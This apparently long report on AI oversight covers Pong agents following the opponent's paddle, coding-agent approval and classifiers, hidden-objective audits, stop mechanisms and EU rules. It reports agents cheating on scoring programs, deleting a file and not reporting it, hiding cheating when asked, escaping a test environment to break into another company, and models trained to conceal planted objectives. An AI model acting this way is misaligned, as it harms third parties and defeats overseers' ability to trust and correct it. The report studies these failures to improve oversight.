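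It is also unclear how well the scores would carry over to people. Rachum and colleagues expect that an explanation that doesn't help the language model is unlikely to help a person, but they accept that an explanation that helps the model may still be useless to people. The first assumption is doubtful for visual explanations. People identified goals best from videos, and a model that works mainly with text and code might learn little from a clip that a person understands easily. The researchers plan to compare the coder's judgements with those of about 12 people with software experience. Until then, they regard the benchmark as a filter for explanation methods rather than a substitute for human studies.

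## Changing Pong and other games to expose agents that rely on shortcuts

Rachum and colleagues would plant every fault in their benchmark, so they would know in advance what an investigator should find. In Pong, researchers found a fault that nobody had planted. Agents comfortably beat the game's built-in opponent and had sensible-looking saliency maps, but played no better than chance once the opponent's paddle was invisible.

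These agents relied on a shortcut, a cue that an agent can follow to earn reward in training but that is not the goal of the task. Researchers had already seen one in CoinRun, where the player is supposed to reach a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, and when researchers moved it, the agents still headed for the end. Watching such an agent play the normal game does not reveal the shortcut, because the cue and the goal coincide there, so an overseer has to change the game to separate them.

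### Following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the Pong shortcut while building agents whose decisions people can read. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas convert the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree. For any frame, a person can follow the tree's yes-or-no tests down to the chosen move. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent turned right because it was more than 15 pixels from the left-hand flag.

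In Pong, the agent chose one move by testing the vertical distance between the two paddles, and it seemed largely to ignore the ball. This works because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth frame, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. An agent that keeps level with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always close to the ball's height. The paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

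They then tested ordinary neural networks that learn from the picture. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. The networks averaged 16.4 in the normal game. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, both these networks and the readable agents fell to the level of random moves. Deep Q-networks dropped in much the same way.

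Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. A viewer would probably find this reassuring, because a player needs to know where all three are to send the ball past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues say their results cast doubt on both the faithfulness of such maps and their level of detail. The lack of detail seems the bigger problem. The map correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to the agent, but not whether the agent used the paddle to aim past it or to find the ball. The highlighted ball was even more misleading, because an agent's outputs can react to the ball even if the agent can't play by watching it.

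The evidence of shortcuts is stronger for the readable agents than for the ordinary networks, because the readable agents' decision tree and failed games point to the same cause. For the networks, the only evidence is the drop in score. They had never seen a Pong screen with one paddle missing, so the unfamiliar picture might have confused them even if they had learned to follow the ball.

To repair the readable agents, the researchers only had to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before, so ignoring the opponent did not hurt their play in the normal game. They could also play when the opponent was invisible, but this finding is less useful, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position can't tell the two versions apart and was bound to pass.

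This way of finding shortcuts requires a nearly perfect list of objects, which the researchers took from the game's memory, and requires people to choose suitable relations. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that a game like Ms. Pacman would need further concepts to describe its maze.

### An earlier explanation of a different Pong agent

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues had explained their strong Pong agent differently, as having learned a precise series of moves against a predictable opponent. They first thought, from watching it play, that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then hit the ball towards the top. They changed their minds because the saliency maps showed little brightness except on the agent's own paddle until it hit the ball, and then only on the ball.

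The two explanations don't necessarily conflict, because the agents were different. The 2018 agent had a memory layer, and the opponent's paddle was not bright while the agent lined up its shot, so there is no sign that it was using the paddle as a guide at that moment. The 2024 networks had no memory layer, saw only the last four frames, and trained with sticky actions, which make a memorised series of moves unreliable.

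The earlier explanation has its own weakness, because the blurring method alters only the current frame. An agent with a memory could have worked out the ball's path from previous frames and had little need to look at the ball again. The ball would then be dark on the map even though the agent had used it.

Two changes to Pong would help show whether the agent relies on a shortcut. Sticky actions would disrupt a memorised series of moves, and making the opponent stop following the ball would disrupt an agent that copied the opponent's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues tried neither change on this agent.

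### Editing the game's memory

The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255, which might stand for the height of a paddle or the number of lives left. If other software overwrites one of these numbers, the game continues from the new value.

*HackAtari*, a tool from 2024, creates new versions of Atari games in this way. *HackAtari Poster*, by Delfosse, Blüml and Gregori, lists four kinds of change: altering how objects look, changing how the game behaves, simplifying the game, and rewarding something other than the usual score. HackAtari works on the original programs, whereas Atrey and colleagues needed rebuilt versions of Breakout and Amidar for their experiments.

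In the "lazy enemy" variant of Pong, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is on the way back to the agent. Both paddles are still on the screen, and the controls and scoring are the same. The opponent should also be easier to beat, since it has less time to get into position.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used the tool to test agents on variants of games they had already learned. The full collection had 224 variants. Against the lazy enemy, which does less than the original opponent, a deep Q-network's average score in Pong fell from 19 to −15. In a typical game, it went from winning about 21–2 to losing about 6–21.

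The score of IMPALA, another kind of agent that learns from the picture, fell only from 9 to 6. A player making random moves scores about −20.7, so IMPALA kept around 90% of its lead over random play, while the deep Q-network kept around 14%. Evidently, not every Pong agent learns to rely on the opponent's paddle. An overseer who tested one agent could not assume that the result held for another, even one that had learned the same game from the same kind of picture. IMPALA also scored lower in the normal game, so an overseer who picked the agent with the higher score would have picked the one with the shortcut.

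### Why the researchers made the games easier

Researchers usually test whether an agent is robust by making its task harder. But people also do worse at harder tasks, so a lower score may show only that the new task is difficult. Delfosse and colleagues reasoned that someone who understands a game should do at least as well when it becomes simpler. If an agent does much worse, it must have learned something other than the game as a person understands it.

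This argument depends on the variants being easier, so to check this the researchers had people play 15 of the games in their original and changed versions. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the analysis included 128 according to the appendix but 134 according to the results.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games and did notably worse only in Ms. Pacman. IMPALA, which adapted best of the agents that learn from the picture, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

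Some of the human improvement may have come from practice, because participants always played the changed version last. If scores in each game had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more improvements would occur only about once in 270 studies, but practice could easily produce that many. Having half of the participants play the changed version first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the change. The margins of error around the human averages are also wide, so the size of the improvement in any one game is uncertain.

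People also had the advantage of being told about the change before they played, judging by the sample page of instructions in the appendix. The agents received no warning and could not have used one. A fairer comparison might have let people discover the change themselves, although in many variants they would presumably have noticed it within seconds.

These problems weaken the claim about how well people adapt, but they don't explain why the agents got worse. Even if people improved only through practice, most of the variants evidently did not make the games much harder for them. The exception is Ms. Pacman, where people also struggled with the changed version, so an agent's lower score is weak evidence that it relied on a shortcut.

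### What else could lower the score

The researchers interpret the drops as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The lazy enemy variant supports this well because it breaks a specific link that other evidence had already shown some agents use. In other games, a drop could have a different cause.

Agents may fail in a changed game simply because the picture is unfamiliar. Changing only the colours made scores collapse in Breakout, Boxing and Riverraid. A new colour doesn't make these games simpler or change which move is best, and it would hardly trouble a person. But the agents had seen the same few colours in millions of frames and had no reason to learn that colour was irrelevant. Calling this a shortcut would stretch the term to cover almost any failure to cope with something new, instead of only cases where the agent used an identifiable cue in place of the right one.

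Removing the source of an agent's points can also lower its score, and some variants of Kangaroo and Seaquest do this by removing enemies. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. The 2024 study found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more points than the rescue. Without monkeys to punch, such an agent scores poorly, which is good evidence that it never learned to rescue the joey. But the fault lies in the reward rather than in a misread cue, since the agent did exactly what the game's scoring encouraged. In the same study, an extra reward for moving towards the joey led readable agents to complete the level.

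An agent that fails after a small change is risky whatever the cause, so the cause may not matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on it, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to repair it. Training with many colour schemes might fix a sensitivity to colour, but a Pong agent that follows the wrong paddle would still follow it.

Comparing two changes to Pong would help show whether an agent fails because it relies on a shortcut or because the picture is unfamiliar. Researchers could first recolour the opponent's paddle but let it follow the ball as usual, so that the agent could still use the paddle's position as a cue. They could then restore the colour and make the opponent stand still. If only the second change hurt the agent, the shortcut would be a much better explanation than the unfamiliar picture.

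Even the lazy enemy has this problem to some extent. Each object looks normal, but the agent has rarely seen the opponent's paddle so far from the height of the ball. In a more demanding test, researchers would predict the agent's exact mistake. Suppose the software held the opponent's paddle 20 pixels above the ball while the ball was travelling towards the agent. A paddle in Pong is 16 pixels high, so an agent that copied its opponent should place its own paddle about 20 pixels too high and miss. General confusion would be unlikely to produce the same error every time. Atrey and colleagues did something similar when they moved the tunnel in Breakout, but they measured the brightness of a saliency map instead of the agent's play.

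### General models and unfamiliar games in 2026

The title of the 2025 paper refers to deep reinforcement learning agents in general, but the agents tested were small networks, each trained on one game. They could not read instructions or learn during the test. The general-purpose models of 2026 can read instructions and take in new information as they play.

Direct evidence on Atari games is old. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since overtaken by newer ones, on seven games with rare rewards. In Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris, it matched or beat specialised agents that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, although it had no training on the games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, it correctly identified what to do, such as fetching a key or jumping a pit, but consistently failed to do it. The Pong agents had nearly the opposite problem,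 since they played skilfully without having learned what mattered.

Newer models have mostly faced ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal. *Schema* (2026) gives the scoring formula, which compares a model's actions with those of people playing for the first time:

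score for a completed level = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a limit of 1.15

A model that takes 40 actions on a level where people took 20 scores 0.25 for that level, and a level it doesn't complete scores 0. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with three levels weighted 1, 2 and 3, a model that matches people on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and never completes the third scores (1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25%.

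Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on games the developers could not study rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol setting the July score. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for a newer OpenAI model.

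A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puzzled OpenAI, because the model had already beaten the full-length video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of the game when that record grew too long. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

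Other harnesses have the model write a program that imitates the game, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. *Twin* (2026) compared one model with and without such a harness, and *Algebraic World Model* (2026) did the same with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports a second result for GPT-6 Astra with a setup called a provider adapter.

| Model | Basic setup | With more support |
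|---|---|---|
| Model tested in *Twin* | 7.8% | 61.1% with a coding harness, 93.3% when it also modelled the game |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | 99.9% when it modelled the game |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% with a provider adapter |

The rows are not directly comparable because Claude Opus 5 played the 25 public games, which developers can study beforehand, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that the organisers keep private. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter by December.

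Part of the difficulty seems to come from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the puzzle games as short strings of text, as closely as possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being told the rules. It averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, though the medians were almost equal, at 24 and 23.

The best general models can therefore work out an unfamiliar game as they play, which the agents in the HackAtari study could not do, so those agents' failures are not evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The puzzle results don't show how such models would cope with a lazy enemy either. Unlike the turn-based puzzles, Pong requires a steady stream of well-timed moves, and nobody seems to have published a test of the 2026 models on HackAtari's variants. General models may also rely on shortcuts, which would be harder to find because their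 training covers far more than one game.

### What an overseer gains from changing the game

An overseer who can edit a game can separate two things that usually go together, without waiting for them to separate naturally. In unmodified Pong, the opponent never stops following the ball, so watching more games would not have exposed the shortcut. With HackAtari, an overseer can make the opponent stop and see the result in a single game. The method works on any agent that can play, because it needs neither access to the agent's weights nor an explanation from the agent.

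An overseer can also use a modified game to check whether retraining has fixed an agent's failure, by running the same variant again. Because the software can restore a saved moment, the original and retrained agents can start from the same position. The overseer should keep a few variants out of the retraining, because an agent that has practised against a lazy enemy may have learned to handle only that one change.

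Deciding what to change is the hard part. Researchers had trained agents on Pong for about a decade before Delfosse and colleagues reported the shortcut, which they found because a decision tree drew their attention to the opponent's paddle. Saliency maps could have done the same. The paddle was bright on the maps of ordinary networks, but viewers accepted this because it fitted a sensible account of the game. An overseer who moved, froze or hid every bright object would have tested three objects in Pong, including the opponent's paddle.

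## How people oversee deployed systems: test drivers, coding agents and model audits

People who oversee deployed systems watch them work on real streets or with real files, and have to notice the few occasions when a system goes wrong. They can rarely pause the situation, edit it and replay the same moment, as an overseer who doubts a Pong agent can.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat, but the software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras and the operator's phone records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is one of the most detailed public accounts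 of an overseer failing to stop a system.

Uber required the operator to watch both the road and the driving system. She was supposed to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, take over in an emergency, and report unusual events on a tablet. She had trained for three weeks, and Uber's programme included practice with motorised dummy pedestrians. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

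| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
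| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough, but it discarded its record of her movements each time it reclassified her. It then treated her as a new object and often predicted that she would stay where she was. It also had no way to predict that someone would deliberately cross the road outside a crosswalk.

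Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the software still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, the car would only slow down gradually. Uber relied on the operator in such an emergency, but the car gave her no signal when the delay began.

Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert because the driving system was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could therefore respond to an alert. But in the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and even an alert at the start of the delay would have given her only 1.2 seconds, so she could have prevented the crash only by noticing the danger herself.

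NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking. This estimate is probably slightly low, because they subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one that isn't braking.

### Why the operator was not watching

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

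The NTSB named the Uber test driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and described it as a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring has found the same effect. People are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so a more reliable system can make its overseer less likely to notice when it fails.

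The crash is an imperfect measure of this effect, because the operator was deliberately breaking the rules by watching a television show. An operator who was trying to concentrate might have done much better. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, so this behaviour was not unique. The true number was probably higher, because Uber checked its in-car camera recordings infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible violation.

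The board also blamed Uber for not properly assessing the risks, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people per car to one, partly because the new tablet made it easier to record events. The second person had been another observer and a reminder to the driver to pay attention.

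Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a test by the British organisation Thatcham Research found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow considerably before hitting it.

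When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerted the driver and notified a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited the cars to 25 mph. With these changes, safety no longer depended on one person staying alert. They matter more on a road than in the Atari blocking study, because a test driver can't slow traffic down the way an overseer can slow a game.

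### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. Until recently, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each command or file edit. This put the user in the same position as the person who blocked moves in Pong, since the agent couldn't act until the user had decided.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual actions. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, though some of those rejections presumably concern what the user wants built, not safety. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop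 paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point in each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

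The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 (89%). The table combines both sets of decisions, with the remaining numbers calculated from the published ones.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

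The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them, about 5%. In this study, adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue. However, Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each dangerous command appeared, so testers who saw one late may have differed in other ways from those who saw one early.

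The people in this study weren't working on their own code, and they might have read the requests more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported a change to its product. It did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, people scored only 13.6%, so they would have to do several times better on their own work to match the classifier.

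Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions where users approved each action, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This evidence is weaker because a language model graded the harm, and because users chose whether to approve actions themselves or use the classifier, so the two groups may have given Claude different kinds of tasks.

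On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It allows actions that seem safe and blocks those that seem risky, much as the Blocker did in the Atari games. In one session inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down programs across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster. Further deletions were waiting that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of GPUs.

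The classifier would not meet Saunders and colleagues' standard of zero catastrophes. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it missed 12% of deliberately malicious actions at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that routine approval requests are a poor way to get careful reviews.

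### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

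Experienced users may interrupt agents more often because they oversee them differently. They let agents work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of checking every step in advance. They may also set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the rise in interruptions as small. It is small compared with the rise in automatic approval, but it is evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop watching.

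The figures can't show whether people's oversight gets better, because Anthropic counted interruptions without knowing which were needed or how often users should have interrupted and didn't. Its text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they learn what Claude can do. They could do this without having tested its judgement.

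By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code through a text terminal had written a rule that approved certain commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. In practice, the alternative to the classifier was therefore often no check, rather than a person reading every command.

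A user who watches a coding agent and interrupts it has a job more like the Tempe operator's than a user who approves each step does. Missing a mistake is usually less serious for the programmer, who can inspect the finished work and undo many errors. But the job is just as hard when the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting records from a company's live database.

### How often different models cheat

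How closely people need to watch an agent depends partly on how often it misbehaves. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by interfering with the program that scores their work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, and the company runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

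Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on this test. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
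| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Even models from the same developer differ greatly, so experience with one Google model would not reliably predict how another behaves. The rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, and agents may cheat more or less often in everyday work.

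A low rate of cheating is good for users, but it makes cheating harder to find by checking samples. If every run by GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 0.8% risk of cheating, a reviewer who checked 20 runs would have an 85% chance of finding none. The reviewer would need to check about 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Someone checking Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably find a case in the first two runs. Saunders and colleagues had the same problem with careful agents in Pong.

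People cannot rely on an agent to say whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most would not admit it when asked.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

An overseer who notices a problem also needs a way to stop it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA cites this as a prominent example of cheating. The people running the test had to deal with harm to another company.

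OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes a central system for tracking and stopping every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. The output also stops if the control system itself fails.

The 35 seconds begin with the decision to intervene. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do add to the delay, and may take much longer. A car travelling at the speed of the one in Tempe would cover more than 2,200 feet in 35 seconds, over six times its distance from the pedestrian when the software first detected her. A 35-second delay may be acceptable for a model spending hours on a research task, but it would be too long to prevent a single harmful command that takes effect at once.

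OpenAI therefore combines stopping with other layers of protection. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. An automatic stop doesn't have to wait for a person to decide, but it works only for events that someone has specified beforehand.

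### Auditing a model with a planted objective

People approve commands and stop jobs while an agent is working. Auditors examine a model before release to find out whether it has an objective its developers did not want. Researchers test auditors by planting such an objective in a model, much as Olson and colleagues planted a flaw in their Space Invaders agent.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. The model had learned about a list of supposed biases in reward models, and it acted on some that its training had never rewarded. This suggests that it had acquired a general objective rather than just a set of habits.

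Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team did not find the objective. It had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only exchange messages with the model.

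This task was much harder than finding the faulty game agent, because the teams had neither two models to compare nor a short list of possible flaws. Three successes out of four is encouraging. But only one team lacked inside access, so its failure is weak evidence about how much that access matters. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and an outside auditor may get neither. The teams also knew they were in an audit exercise, which gave them a good reason to keep looking if their first few tests found nothing.

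Testing auditing tools on one model with one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. The researchers trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates the models, and the researchers vary its tools to see which ones help it succeed more often.

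The main result, as Rachum and colleagues summarise it, is that tools which score well in standalone tests often fail to help an investigator. Suppose a tool lists 20 topics to which a model reacts unusually, and one of them is the planted behaviour. The tool passes a standalone test because the right topic is on the list, but an investigator still has to pick out that topic, think of a way to test it, and recognise the result. If the other 19 look just as suspicious, the list may waste more time than it saves.

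Pando, another 2026 study of audits, compared questioning a model with using tools that examine its internal workings. Rachum and colleagues report that most of these tools did no better than questioning when both methods had the same budget. The equal budget matters because an investigator could use the time spent on a complicated tool to ask more questions.

These findings don't contradict the success of the three teams that had inside access, because those teams could combine several methods and search the training data as well as the network. But the studies, like the Breakout survey with hint pixels, give us reason not to judge a tool only by whether it finds the right signal.

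AuditBench measures how well an AI investigator audits models, so its results may not carry over to people. Planted objectives may also leave clearer traces than those that arise gradually as a side effect of ordinary training, because researchers train them into the model on purpose. On the other hand, a model that has learned not to admit to its behaviour may be harder to audit.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of oversight

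The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

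The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it isn't working properly. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. They also need the power to ignore, override or reverse the output, to decide not to use the system, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

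Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Uber removed a similar safeguard when it took the second person out of its test cars.

Under the original Act, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI that forms part of certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, to allow more time for the technical standards that developers would follow.

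Article 14 would not directly cover most of the systems described above, because separate EU rules govern cars and a general coding agent is not normally high-risk. But the Tempe crash is a useful test of the abilities Article 14 lists for overseers. The operator had learned about the driving system's limits and could take control at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a knob. She lacked effective protection against complacency, and Article 14 requires only that developers enable an overseer to remain aware of that danger. It sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer has to catch. Developers could measure how many are caught by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, but Article 14 does not specifically require such a test.

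## Which properties of games make oversight look easier or harder

An overseer's performance in a game experiment depends partly on the game and on how the researchers set up the task. The table lists eight properties that help the overseer and three that hinder. Few researchers have varied one property while keeping the rest fixed, so most entries rest on comparisons between studies and are less certain than results from controlled tests.

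| Property | Experiment that shows its effect | Oversight looks | Do deployments share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known score | Montezuma's Revenge: the score exposed an agent that was exploiting a frozen reward model | Easier | Only for tasks with a checkable answer |
| Everything visible on one screen | Simulated robot hand: raters couldn't judge depth and approved a false grasp | Easier | Rarely |
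| Rules people learn in minutes | Strategy game: without reward bars, people with relevant experience described the agent better | Easier | Rarely |
| A clock the overseer can slow | Pong: the person blocking moves could slow the game; in simulated driving, people reacted late | Easier | Coding agents can wait, but cars can't |
| Free replay | Pong: researchers changed the opponent's behaviour and ran the game again | Easier | Partly, through logs and simulations |
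| Failures avoidable at the last moment | Lava mazes and CoinRun: combining five agents' decisions helped only in the mazes | Easier | Sometimes |
| An announced flaw | Image classifiers: no explanation worked for people who had no warning of planted cues | Easier | Rarely |
| An agent with no model of its overseer | Chatbots trained on simulated users: they manipulated only the vulnerable ones | Easier | Not reliably |
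| Fast play | Ms. Pacman: viewers struggled to follow moving heat maps | Harder | Cars do, but coding agents can wait |
| Strategies unlike a person's | Strategy game: people predicted some moves no better than chance | Harder | Partly |
| Networks that can't say what they are doing | Ms. Pacman: people shown saliency maps identified goals no better than by guessing | Harder | Language models can answer questions, but not always truthfully |

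### A known score, a full view and simple rules

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people need explanations of a system when nobody has fully specified what it should achieve. One of its examples is a medical system that controls patients' cholesterol without considering whether they will keep to the treatment. Researchers who treat a game's score as the goal avoid this problem, and they can check an overseer's judgement against the score.

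The score often helps the researchers more than the participants. Participants who compared agents in Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders, for example, could not rely on it. The score helps researchers most when they are themselves the overseers, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

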